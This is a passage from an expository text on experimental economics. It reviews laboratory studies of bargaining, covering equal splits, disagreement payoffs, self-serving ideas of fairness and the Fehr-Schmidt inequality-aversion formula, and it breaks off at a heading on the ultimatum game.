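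This pattern conflicts with Nash's condition that removing a deal the parties would not have chosen should leave their choice unchanged. A pair that prefers 60 each to both unequal deals should also prefer it to either one alone. Galeotti and colleagues explain the violation as a compromise effect. An equal deal that lies between two opposite unequal deals is attractive as a middle position as well as for its equality. Each person gives up their favourite deal and can point to the other's concession.

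With only one unequal deal, the equal deal is no longer in the middle. It is what the unfavoured person wants, and the favoured person can reply that the other has little to lose. When the choice was between 50 each and a single deal of 40 and 120, 39 percent of conversations included a remark like "I gain more than you lose". When the list also included the reverse deal, 11 percent did. So how reasonable the equal deal looks can depend on the other deals available, and a theory cannot capture this if it scores each deal separately.

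### Equal hens or equal money

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), participants earned money from the goods they divided, so they could split either the goods or the money equally. The 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, ran imaginary chicken farms and sold the eggs to the experimenters for one euro cent or one yen each. In each round, a new pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how much tax the farmer paid, and how many hens the farmer would get if the talks failed. Both farmers knew all of this, and an on-screen calculator showed what each would earn from any division.

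When the farms were identical, 90 of 105 pairs took 75 hens each. In the next round, one farmer's hens laid two eggs and the other's laid one, so with 75 hens each, the farmers would earn 150 and 75. If the farmer with the better hens took 50 and the other took 100, each would earn 100, but their total would fall from 225 to 200. Of the 92 pairs that agreed, 59 chose equal money and 15 chose equal hens. More pairs chose equal money than equal hens in both cities, but the margin was much larger in Tokyo (39 to 6) than in Paris (20 to 9).

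As in the chip experiments, the participants compared earnings, so scale invariance, which would have kept the division at 75 hens each, did not hold. Over all twelve rounds, a farmer whose hens laid one more egg ended up with about 16 fewer hens.

Navarro and Veszteg checked the agreements against several other formal properties:

- Efficiency held almost without exception, since 99 percent of agreements used all 150 hens.
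- Symmetry held too, because farmers in identical positions nearly always got identical shares.
- Monotonicity, the idea behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, held in that a tax that made a farmer's usual earnings unattainable left that farmer with less.
- Midpoint domination requires that each side get at least half of the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Overall, 89 percent of agreements met it, but only a third did in the round just described, because 100 is less than half of the 240 that the farmer with the better hens could have earned.

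The farmers' choices also supported the condition that the compromise effect violates, since taxes that ruled out only deals they would not have chosen made no detectable difference. This finding may differ from that of Galeotti and colleagues because of which deals remained. A tax on high incomes still left the farmers many deals on either side of the equal one. Removing one of two unequal deals from a short list leaves none on that side, so the equal deal is no longer a compromise.

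### Equality against the disagreement payoff

In five of the twelve rounds, equal shares of the money would have left one farmer worse off than walking away. Theorists usually rule out such agreements from the start. Kalai and Smorodinsky, for instance, assumed that the two players would never both accept one.

In one of these rounds, each of the first farmer's hens laid two eggs and each of the second's laid one. If the talks failed, the first would get 90 hens, worth 180, and the second would get 30 hens, worth 30. The rules recommend quite different deals in this case.

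| Rule | Hens | Money | Share of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 24% |
| Deal-me-out | 90 and 60 | 180 and 60 | 16% |
| Equal gains | 100 and 50 | 200 and 50 | 20% |
| Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 105 and 45 | 210 and 45 | 1% |

The deal-me-out solution gives both sides equal money if each does at least as well as it would by walking away. If one side would do worse, that side gets exactly its disagreement payoff and the other side keeps the rest. Here the first farmer can get 180 without an agreement, which is more than the 100 from an equal split, so that farmer receives 90 hens, worth 180, and the other farmer gets the remaining 60. If the first farmer's disagreement payoff were 90, it would have no effect, and both would get 100. But under the Nash and equal-gains rules, any increase in a side's disagreement payoff normally improves its deal.

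Of the six rules that Navarro and Veszteg tested, deal-me-out came closest on average to the agreements bargainers reached over all twelve rounds. Equal money matched the most agreements exactly, at 46 percent, and deal-me-out matched 43 percent. Some agreements count toward both figures, because the two rules give the same split whenever equal money leaves nobody below the disagreement payoff.

How often people accepted equal money at a loss depended partly on the size of the loss. Agreements on equal money made up 32 percent of all agreements in the two rounds where the favoured farmer had to give up 17 percent of the disagreement payoff, and 19 percent in the two rounds where the loss was 44 percent. Nobody agreed to equal money in the round where the loss was 62 percent.

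The size of the sacrifice can't fully explain how often bargainers chose equal money, because the 32 percent figure combines two rounds with the same proportional sacrifice but different results. In one round, 44 percent of agreements gave equal money, and in the other, 18 percent did. In the round with more equality, both farmers would have received 60 hens if the talks failed, and the favoured one was better off only because of better hens. In the other round the hens were equally good, but one farmer would have received 90 and the other 30. An advantage in the number of hens may be easier to defend than one in what they lay, but two rounds are too few to tell.

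It is also unclear why the favoured farmers gave in. Each could have earned more by pressing a button to quit. Over half of the agreements that left someone below the disagreement payoff came from pairs in which the poorer farmer opened by proposing equal money and refused less. Of the pairs that reached no agreement, 64 percent failed because the farmer in the weaker position would not take less than the other, even when the offer was better than nothing. Some favoured farmers may have thought an equal split was right, while others may have yielded to pressure or misread their position. The farms were assigned at random, so nobody could claim to have earned a strong one.

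More generally, disagreement payoffs had surprisingly little influence. Each extra hen that participants would receive if negotiations failed raised their share of the agreement by only about a tenth of a hen, or roughly three tenths in rounds where equal money payoffs conflicted with a disagreement payoff. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) describe such restraint as a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. Another 84 participants divided plain tokens instead of hens and behaved in much the same way, so the hens did not cause the restraint.

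### When an equal split is worse for both

Giving up some of the total for equality is easier to understand than choosing a deal that is worse for everyone. Hardly anyone chose such a deal in the short-list experiment, but about half of the pairs did in another experiment.

In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) paired 192 participants, nearly all students at the University of Bonn, to divide four indivisible goods. Each pair had ten minutes to negotiate by chat. A table on the screen showed what every combination of goods was worth to each person in Taler, an experimental currency worth 24 to the euro. The values were not additive. For example, two goods were worth 7 and 3 Taler to one person separately, but 75 together.

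In one problem, one division paid both people 45 Taler, and another paid one of them 46 and the other 75. Of the 43 pairs that reached an agreement, 22 chose 45 each and 19 chose 46 and 75. Each pair that chose equality gave up 31 Taler, or about €1.30, of which one person's share was 4 cents.

A likely reason for the difference from the short-list experiment is that the better deal was harder to find. Participants in Norwich compared two or three deals, while those in Bonn had to match up two columns of sixteen bundles. Of the 22 pairs that settled on 45 each, only four had discussed the possibility of both doing better, compared with 11 of the 19 pairs that chose 46 and 75. Some pairs that didn't discuss it may not have noticed it, while in others one person may have noticed but preferred not to mention that their partner could earn 75. The size of the less favoured person's gain doesn't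 explain the difference between the experiments, because people in the short-list experiment readily moved from 40 each to 40 and 120, although one of them gained nothing.

*How robust is the equal split?* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) reports a later experiment in which two bargainers could pay each other, which opened up better deals for both. Equal splits remained common even when they left some of the possible gains unused. The researchers conclude that people put equality first when efficient deals are complicated to find, and efficiency first when they are easy to find.

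Herreiner and Puppe summarize their results in a rule of thumb. Bargainers look for the most equal deal and take it if it is efficient. If it isn't, they move to a deal that is better for both, unless that creates too much inequality. More than 90 percent of agreements fit this rule, but it is permissive, allowing both a deal of 45 each and one that gives 46 to one side and 75 to the other. Galeotti and colleagues dispute the first half of the rule, because their participants often passed over an efficient equal deal, such as 50 each. The Bonn problems could not have revealed this tendency, because the total from an equal and efficient deal there was always close to the greatest possible.

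### Equal ranks when the money is hidden

Other pairs in the Bonn experiment saw how each person ranked the sixteen bundles, but the only values they knew were 100 Taler for all four goods together and zero for none. Because they could not tell which divisions paid both people equally, they equalised ranks instead. In one problem, 19 of 23 pairs agreed on a division that gave each person his or her eighth-best bundle, although the bundles were worth 53 Taler to one person and 42 to the other.

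Pairs gave up equal ranks more readily than equal money. In the problems where the rank-equal division was inefficient, only 6 of 186 pairs kept it. The clearest comparison is between two problems that each had a single deal better for both people than the most equal one. In the problem that showed money, 14 of 23 pairs in the first group to face it kept the most equal deal, compared with 2 of 24 pairs in the problem that showed ranks.

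This complicates the explanation based on search, because people who saw ranks had just as many bundles to look through and usually found the better deal. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that uncertainty made the inequality tolerable, since a difference of two ranks might be worth a lot of money or almost none. Both explanations may be partly right. Two people who find a deal paying each exactly 45 Taler have a good reason to stop looking, and moving to 46 and 75 creates a gap that both can measure. People who find equal ranks have less reason to think the deal is fair, so they keep searching.

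Equal shares also mattered a little. In one problem, two efficient deals each gave one person their fifth-best bundle and the other their eighth-best. The first deal gave each person two goods, and the second split the goods three to one. Fourteen pairs chose the even split and three chose the uneven one. In another problem, however, 8 of 23 pairs agreed on a three-to-one split. Counting goods seems to have helped people choose between deals that were otherwise about equally fair.

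### Does fairness talk follow habit?

All these results concern what people agreed to. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) steered participants towards different solutions and then also asked them what they considered fair.

They used 21 groups of twelve students at the University of Michigan. In each game, two players privately demanded some number of lottery tickets for a $10 prize. If the two demands were compatible, both players got what they had asked for, and otherwise they usually got nothing. The possible deals favoured the first role, so that more equality meant a smaller total:

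| Solution | First role | Second role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Greatest total | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

Each group began with ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands slowly converged on one of these solutions. Then the students played forty games against each other. The practice could get groups to start near any of the four solutions. But groups that started at equal gains soon moved away, and after the forty games the typical demands in the main experiment's five such groups averaged 6.7 and 3.5. Groups that started at the Nash solution stayed there, and those that started at the greatest total moved back towards it.

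Players moved away from equal gains for strategic reasons. Demands slightly beyond the limit still had a good chance of success, so a player in the first role who faced demands of about 4.1 did better by asking for 4.6. Once enough players did this, those in the second role had to ask for less. The movement stopped where players in neither role could gain by changing their demands. The screen made this reasoning easy by showing the expected number of tickets for any demand, but groups without this aid also drifted away from equal gains.

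Afterwards, the students moved two markers to show a fair amount for each role. Each group's typical answer closely matched how its members had ended up playing. Across the groups, the median fair amount was one ticket higher for each additional ticket in the median final demand, and final demands accounted for 73 percent of the variation in fair amounts. In one group, the first role ended at 8.15 tickets and the median fair amount was 7.85. In another group playing the same game, the first role ended at 6.35 tickets and the median fair amount was 5.55.

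One could object, then, that people's statements about fairness only reflect what they are used to. If so, asking them whether a deal is fair would reveal their history and little about any standard they hold. Binmore and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that norms can adapt quite quickly to what is stable in a game and that players may be only dimly aware of this.

The match is much weaker for individuals. Their own last demands accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in what they called fair, so people with similar last demands still gave very different answers. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a group might have settled near 7 tickets because its members thought 7 was fair. Only 35 percent of the students said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation. The rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had, which suggests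 that many did not see the game as a test of fairness.

The design also makes unequal payoffs easier to call fair, because the students played each role about half the time. A deal of 8.4 and 2.9 tickets was unequal between the roles, but over forty games it gave everyone an average of 5.65 tickets per game, compared with 4.1 under equal gains. A student who called it fair could have been thinking of similar utility over the whole session. Someone who always played the second role might have answered differently.

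Habits formed in the laboratory cannot explain everything bargainers do, either. The chicken farmers who divided their hens 75 and 75 did so in their first round, although they may well have brought a habit of equal division with them.

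## Unequal claims and self-serving ideas of fairness

The chicken farmers in Paris and Tokyo owed their good or bad farms to chance. But people who negotiate over salaries or the proceeds of a joint business usually think they have a claim to a particular amount, because they worked for it, paid for it or were promised it. These claims make equality harder to define. If two business partners invested different sums, equality could mean that they take home the same amount, make the same profit or earn the same return on each dollar invested.

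*When Norms are Abandoned* (Pham, Jiang and Kamijo, 2025) illustrates the difference with a pot of 2,000 that grew from contributions of 400 and 100.

| Rule | Contributed 400 | Contributed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gain | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 |

Equal division is the simplest form of equal shares. Equal gain returns each person's contribution and splits the remaining 1,500 in half, which is a form of similar utility measured from each person's starting point. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same result as equal gain if both people get their contributions back when the talks fail. Proportional division pays each person four times what they put in. The larger contributor does best under proportional division and the smaller one under equal division, and each can call the rule they prefer fair.

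### A claim with no power behind it

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) studied claims that the parties can no longer meet in full. They mention United Airlines, which negotiated wage cuts with its unions in 2002 and 2003 to avoid bankruptcy. The highly paid pilots took a 29 percent cut and the flight attendants a 9 percent cut.

In the experiment, 90 first-year students in Vienna played heads of department in an imaginary firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. Both members of each pair took a general knowledge quiz. The firm's policy was to pay 1,660 points to whoever answered more questions correctly and 830 to the other. The pair then rolled two dice. They received these salaries if the total was 11 or 12. Otherwise, the budget fell to 2,050 points, worth about €15, and they had fifteen minutes to agree by computer on how to divide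 it. If they failed, each earned only the fee for showing up.

Winning the quiz gave no bargaining power, because both people faced the same loss if the talks failed and either could propose anything. In Nydegger and Owen's experiment, every pair in the same symmetrical position had split a dollar equally.

Before bargaining, the students privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. On average, quiz winners thought the winner should get 64.0 percent, and losers thought 61.6 percent. The most common answer was two thirds, which is proportional to the claims, and only a few people said half. Most losers did not think equal shares were fair, even though they stood to gain most from them.

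The agreements gave winners 60.5 percent on average. The most frequent agreement gave them two thirds, and only 11 percent of agreements were equal splits. In the chat, 33 of the winners' 42 fairness messages argued for something near the proportional split, as did 13 of the losers' 28, although the losers usually proposed a somewhat smaller share for the winner.

Losers who privately thought a larger share was fair for the winner also made higher opening offers. Winners' judgements did not predict their opening demands, probably because most winners gave nearly the same answer. Both sides left room to bargain. Winners who made an opening offer thought 66.7 percent was fair and asked for 71.6 percent, while losers thought 61.1 percent was fair for the winner and offered 52.4 percent.

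In about half of the pairs, the two people's ideas of a fair share added up to more than the whole budget. When such pairs reached an agreement, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for pairs whose ideas were compatible. They also made smaller and later concessions. The theory in *Fixation of inequality and emergence of the equal split norm* (Kamijo, 2023) predicts a similar pattern, in which talks end at once when the two sides' initial expectations form a stable pair, and delay or failure is more likely otherwise.

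The evidence on outright failure to agree is weaker. Of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money, seven failed to agree. The two people in these pairs differed in their ideas of fairness by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points in the pairs that agreed, but with so few failures the gap could easily be due to chance. Gächter and Riedl find only an indirect connection. The pairs that failed had started further apart and conceded less, and both behaviours varied with the private judgements of fairness.

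The judgements may not have caused any of this. In a further 22 pairs, students answered the arbitrator question before taking the quiz, so nobody knew who would win. Later winners and losers gave almost identical answers, about 62 percent for the winner, and the agreements were much like those in the main experiment. But a person's answer no longer predicted his or her offers, speed or final deal. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit to an idea of fairness only once they know their position. Less charitably, students who knew their position may have already decided what to aim for and described it as fair. The follow-up can't settle the matter, because only 17 of its pairs agreed and a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

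### Power with no claim behind it

Disagreement payoffs are the reverse case, since they give a side power whether or not it has done anything to deserve them. Suppose two people divide a sum M and would get v₁ and v₂ if they failed to agree. The equal-gain rule gives the first person v₁ + (M − v₁ − v₂)/2, or (M + v₁ − v₂)/2. Under this rule, an extra dollar of disagreement payoff adds 50 cents to a person's share. The chicken farmers' disagreement payoffs had much less effect than that.

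Claims may help explain the weak response that puzzled Anbarci and Feltovich. Pham and colleagues list Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments among those in which chance assigned the disagreement payoffs and the equal split dominated. When participants earned their positions by working at a task, equal splits became less common. So bargainers appear to concede more readily to an advantage the other side has earned than to one that only makes it less dependent on a deal. The Vienna students even conceded to an earned claim that was no longer backed by any bargaining power. But these experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the weak response is due to claims.

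### Choosing a rule before knowing who it favours

If people hold a standard of fairness, they should keep to it even when it leaves them with less. Pham and colleagues tested this with 114 students in Japan. The students first chose equal division, equal gain or proportional division as their preferred rule. Then they did a tedious task, moving sliders on a screen. In each of eight rounds, the computer paired them with someone new and gave the better performer 400, 500 or 600 yen and the other person 100, 200 or 300. Both amounts went into a common pot, which grew to between 1,000 and 2,000 yen. If the pair failed to agree on how to divide it, each person got back only their own contribution.

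Pham and colleagues found that 40 percent of the students chose equal gain, 35 percent proportional division and 25 percent equal division. They had expected proportional division to be the clear favourite, because the pot grew in proportion to the contributions. Women chose equal gain most often (47 percent) and men proportional division (43 percent).

When two people who preferred the same rule met, they saw how much it would pay each of them. Either could refuse to apply it and negotiate instead. The table shows the percentage who refused, by the size of their own contribution.

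| Preferred rule | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 36% | 67% |
| Equal gain | 33% | 17% | 22% | 28% | 24% | 28% |
| Proportional division | 90% | 66% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Only large contributors refused equal division, and almost all those who refused proportional division were small contributors. Refusals of equal gain were not clearly related to contribution size. Overall, people kept to their rule in 74 percent of these decisions, but one refusal was enough to open a negotiation, so 48 percent of the pairs bargained.

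People refused proportional division about twice as often as equal division (33 percent against 15), and Pham and colleagues conclude that attachment to equality is stronger. But people may have refused proportional division more often because it cost them more. In the example with contributions of 400 and 100, equal division pays the larger contributor 150 less than equal gain would, while proportional division pays the smaller contributor 450 less than equal gain would.

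Negotiated outcomes were usually closest to equal gain, whatever rule people had started with. It was the nearest rule for 46 percent of private demands and 52 percent of agreements reached in open negotiation. But a rule that lies between two others is more likely to count as nearest. With contributions of 400 and 100, any deal that gives the larger contributor between 1,075 and 1,375 counts as closest to equal gain, even if the two people simply met somewhere in the middle. Still, some students argued in the chat that equal gain was the most equitable rule.

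### How far apart the two sides' ideas are

Psychologists call the tendency to judge fairness in one's own favour a self-serving or egocentric bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe an early demonstration by Messick and Sentis. People imagined that one person had worked ten hours and another had worked seven and received $25. When they imagined working the ten hours themselves, they thought they should get $35.24, close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give. When the other person had worked the ten hours, the same people thought $30.29 was fair, which is about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal totals.

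Thompson and Loewenstein looked for the bias in negotiations. In their first experiment, 42 business students negotiated a steel company's wage in pairs, with one student representing the union and the other management. Both sides read the same five-page case, then privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. After two days without an agreement, the union went on strike, which cost both sides more each day. On average, the union side put the fair wage at $10.61 and management put it at $10.46.

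Pairs whose ideas of a fair wage were further apart had longer strikes. Thompson and Loewenstein estimate the length of a strike as 5.4 days plus 13.6 days for each dollar of difference, so even a 15-cent difference corresponds to about two extra days. The size of the difference accounted for 24 percent of the variation in strike length. Pairs who agreed on the fair wage could still expect a strike of more than five days, so other causes mattered more.

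In the second experiment, 90 pairs negotiated teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. Half the pairs judged the fair salary before bargaining and half afterwards.

| | Asked before bargaining | Asked after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fair salary according to the teachers' side | $25,250 | $25,154 |
| Fair salary according to the school board's side | $24,895 | $24,984 |
| Difference | $355 | $170 |
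| Correlation of the difference with strike length | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The difference was about half as large after bargaining. Perhaps negotiators learned from the other side's offers, or came to regard whatever they had settled for as fair, as Binmore and colleagues' students seem to have done. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because different people answered before and after.

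Thompson and Loewenstein expected the bias to be stronger in complicated disputes, where each side can find some argument in its favour. They therefore gave some pairs a page of background that other readers had rated as neutral. It raised the salary that the teachers' side thought fair by about $150, but had no clear effect on the board's side. Of the pairs who read it, 22 percent agreed on the halfway salary of $25,000, compared with 43 percent of those who did not. Afterwards, negotiators remembered more facts that favoured their own side (4.2 on average) than the other (3.5), although they did not rate their own side's facts as more important. Selective memory could therefore explain part of the bias.

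Complexity may also explain why the bias was so small in Vienna, where the two roles differed by only about 2.5 percentage points. A single quiz with a clear winner gives the loser few grounds for argument, though the Vienna losers agreed more than the winners did that the quiz was a matter of luck.

### Compensation for an earlier loss

Negotiators can also disagree about how far back to look when judging what is fair. In *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015), 392 people in Budapest, nearly all students, answered trivia questions in pairs and earned money together. The experimenters split the first round's earnings equally in some pairs and gave everything to the person with more correct answers in the others, although the choice of questions made winning largely a matter of luck. Everyone then answered new questions, and each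 pair had two chances to submit compatible demands for the new earnings. If both attempts failed, the pair lost a fifth of the money and a random draw divided the rest.

Among pairs in which one person had taken everything in the first round, 28 percent failed to agree, compared with 8 percent of pairs that had split the money equally. When first-round losers were paired with a winner who had profited at someone else's expense, only 9 percent failed to agree. Losing therefore made people hard to deal with only when they faced the person who had gained from their loss.

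The demands fit this account. After a failed first attempt, losers who faced the same winner again asked for 55 percent on average, while those winners asked for 47 percent. Forty-one percent of these losers repeated their first demand exactly, compared with 14 percent of the winners.

Two people can both believe in similar utility and still make incompatible demands, because they may apply it to different periods. Someone who wants both people to end up equally well off over the whole session has a reason to compensate the loser, while someone who considers only the second round has a reason to split the new money equally. Each person also has a financial reason to prefer one of these periods. Dezső and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the losers' demands rested on any view of fairness, because they asked about fairness only in a survey after the negotiation and participants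 could not send messages while bargaining.

### The United States and Japan

Most early research on this bias took place in Western countries. Gelfand, Higgins and colleagues (2002), in *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation*, argue that the bias depends on how a culture teaches people to see themselves. In the United States, people learn to stand out and feel good about their strengths, while in Japan they learn to examine their weaknesses and fit in. Gelfand and colleagues therefore expected the bias to be weaker among Japanese students than American students, and across four studies they found that it was.

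- In one study, students listed fair and unfair acts and noted whether they or other people did them more often. Americans credited themselves with fair acts and others with unfair ones much more than Japanese students did.
- In another, students described a recent conflict and rated how an objective observer would see each side's behaviour. On a seven-point scale, Americans put their own behaviour 2.2 points above the other person's, and Japanese students put theirs 1.0 point above.
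- Students also read an offer in an imaginary negotiation that gave them most of what they wanted on their most important issue. Americans rated its fairness at 3.4 out of 7 and Japanese students at 4.5.
- Finally, 90 pairs negotiated a deal over advertising. Of the Japanese pairs, 93 percent reached an agreement, compared with 74 percent of the American pairs, and their agreements were worth about 11 percent more.

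Most of these studies measured whether people think they behave more fairly than others, not whether they prefer a definition of fairness that gives them more. An American might believe she is unusually honest and still propose an equal split. The study of the imaginary offer comes closer to measuring that preference, but people could have rated the offer low because they had high ambitions, and nobody rated it from the other side. Students from two countries also differ in ways other than how they see themselves, so the difference in agreements may have other causes.

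The bias was weaker in Japan, but Japanese students still rated themselves as fairer than others on average. The students who abandoned rules that paid them badly in Pham and colleagues' experiment were also in Japan, so modesty about their own conduct evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning a rule once it costs them money.

### Is fairness a cover for self-interest?

A sceptic could take this to mean that people use fairness only as a cover for self-interest. Several respectable standards of fairness apply to almost any division. If people choose the one that pays them most and drop it when it stops paying, a theory of bargaining can leave fairness out and include only what each side wants. The best evidence for this view comes from Pham and colleagues' experiment. Among people who had chosen proportional division as their preferred rule, nine in ten refused it when they had contributed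 the smallest amount, and nobody refused it when they had contributed 500 or 600 yen.

The Vienna students gave their judgements privately, before bargaining, so they had no reason to disguise self-interest as fairness. The losers still said that the winner should get more than 60 percent, even though an equal split was available, familiar, easy to defend and better for them. Gächter and Riedl regard the losers' behaviour as the clearest sign that fairness is more than a cover for self-interest. When they reached an agreement, losers accepted on average about €1.50 less than half of the budget, although their bargaining position was as strong as the winners'.

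People also accept losses to avoid deals they think unfair. In the steel company negotiation, a seven-day strike, about the average length, cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. The two sides' average ideas of a fair wage differed by 15 cents, which was worth only $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Management therefore lost nearly twice as much in such a strike as it would have by conceding the full 15 cents. The money was imaginary, but the students' course grades depended on how well they did compared with others in the same role.

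Costly strikes alone do not refute the sceptic, since a greedy negotiator can also hold out too long by mistake. The Budapest experiment provides better evidence. Losers who faced a new partner had lost just as much in the first round, and played under the same rules, as losers who faced the person who had profited, so greed should have made both groups equally stubborn. Yet pairs failed about three times as often when the loser faced the person who had profited. Failure meant an expected 40 percent of the new earnings, less than an equal split would have paid. Resentment might explain this as well as a principle would, but it is hard to describe resentment at an undeserved gain without some idea of what each person deserved.

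Even the norm-choice experiment only partly supports the sceptical view that people's ideas of fairness are self-serving. Of the students who preferred equal division and had contributed 500 yen, 64 percent kept to the rule, although equal gain would have paid them 100 to 200 yen more. But keeping to it also spared them the risk of a failed negotiation, so not all of their restraint came from principle. People refused to follow the rule they had chosen in 35 percent of cases when they could negotiate freely, but in only 20 percent when they had to make a single demand without communicating.

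Self-serving beliefs about fairness can also be sincere. A person who honestly believes that two thirds is fair may hold out longer than someone who is bluffing, and so may do better. In Vienna, quiz winners who thought a larger share fair earned more on average, even when failed negotiations were counted as zero. But self-interest moved the students' judgements by only 2.5 percentage points, while the equal and proportional splits were almost 17 points apart.

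## How the payoff gap and one's own payoff affect perceived unfairness

People can dislike a deal because they get less than the other side, or because they get little. Many deals give them both reasons. If Ana takes all the books and Ben all the lamps, his 40 points are 10 fewer than he would get from an even split of everything, and 40 fewer than Ana gets. The deal that gives Ana three books gives Ben only the first reason, because his 55 points are fewer than Ana's 60 but more than the 50 he would get from an even split. Ben should prefer this deal to the even split if he cares only about his own payoff, but he should prefer the even split if he cares enough about the payoff gap, even though it gives both of them fewer points.

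### Rating payoffs for oneself and someone else

Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, estimated how much each complaint matters. Participants imagined being in a dispute and rated how satisfied they would be with various outcomes, each of which gave one payoff to them and another to the other party. A formula of this form fitted the ratings closely:

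satisfaction = value of own payoff − effect of being behind − effect of being ahead

At most one of the last two terms applies to any outcome, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. Researchers call such a formula a social utility function because it includes another person's payoff as well as one's own.

When their own payoff was fixed, participants were typically much less satisfied if the other party got more than they did, and slightly less satisfied if the other party got less. In both directions, the first few dollars of difference mattered most. Going from equality to $100 behind would therefore reduce satisfaction more than going from $100 to $200 behind.

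Although people mildly dislike being ahead, they may still accept an advantage. An extra $100 widens the gap, but the benefit of having the money can easily outweigh the discomfort.

Loewenstein and his co-authors also varied whether the dispute was personal or about business, and whether the two people were on good, neutral or bad terms. Both factors strongly affected how participants felt about getting more than the other person, but not how they felt about getting less. People seem to resent getting less almost regardless of who gets more.

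### Rating one deal or choosing between two

The weight people put on the gap also depends on how a researcher asks the question. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, compared people's ratings of single outcomes with their choices between outcomes. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant and the neighbour $500 each, and another gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800.

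When participants saw the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal one as more acceptable. When they saw both together, 75 percent preferred the one that gave them $600 and the neighbour $800. These figures come from *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a 1999 review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues.

According to the review, this happens because some features of an option are hard to judge in isolation. Someone who sees only the $600 settlement cannot tell whether $600 is a lot, but can see at once that the neighbour gets more. Seeing the $500 settlement as well makes the value of $600 much clearer.

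Hsee tested this idea with two CD changers, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one machine would pay an average of $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with better sound ($228 versus $204). When students also learned the range of sound ratings on the market, they would pay more for the machine with better sound whether they saw one machine or both.

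If payoffs work the same way, telling negotiators the range of payoffs they could have received should make the gap matter less to them. The CD experiment doesn't establish this because it involved no second person. MBA students also showed similar reversals when they judged job offers, even though they presumably had some idea of what a good salary was. Hsee and his co-authors reply that seeing two offers together makes salaries easier to judge even for people who know the market.

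These reversals may help explain why the pairs in Norwich, who chose from short lists of deals, so rarely kept an equal deal when another was better for one person and no worse for the other. Someone who receives a single proposal is more like the participants who saw one settlement at a time, and may react more strongly to a payoff gap.

### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Economists often use a simpler social utility function from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, then

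U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" term is how far the person is behind, and the second is how far the person is ahead. Each is zero otherwise. The weights α and β measure how much each point of being behind or ahead, respectively, bothers the person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead by the same amount.

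A person with an α of 1 would give up a dollar if this cost the better-off side two dollars or more. With an α of 4, a loss of $1.25 to the other side would be enough. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is equally happy to keep a dollar or hand it over. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, because at 1 a person would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead. They also assume that β is never negative, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. They think such people exist but would hardly affect behaviour in the games they study.

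The table applies the formula to Ben. It treats his points and Ana's as comparable, as the formula requires.

| Deal (Ana, Ben) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Three books to Ana (60, 55) | 55 | 52.5 | 50 | 35 |
| All books to Ana (80, 40) | 40 | 20 | 0 | −120 |

Ben's utility from the deal with three books is 55 − 5α. Compared with the even split, it gives him 5 more points but puts him 5 points behind Ana. These effects cancel out when α is exactly 1, so he prefers this deal if his α is lower and the even split if it is higher. He always prefers the even split to the deal that gives Ana all the books, even if α is zero, because that deal gives him fewer points and creates a larger gap. If his α is above 1, he would rather have no deal than that one, even though no deal leaves both of them with nothing.

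Ana is ahead in both unequal deals, so her view depends on β. She always prefers three books to the even split. If her β is above about 0.57, she also prefers three books to all four, because 60 − 5β is then more than 80 − 40β.

Halving Ben's scores changes the result. He then gains only 2.5 points by moving from the even split to the deal with three books, while the gap grows by 7.5, so he prefers the three-book deal only if his α is below a third. Like the equal-gains and maximin rules, the formula is not scale-invariant.

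The formula also takes equal payoffs as the standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for laboratory games where strangers start as equals and get their roles by chance, but they consider the right standard elsewhere an empirical question. Equal payoffs would be a poor standard for the students in Vienna, since even those who lost the quiz thought the winner should get over 60 percent.

### The ultimatum game

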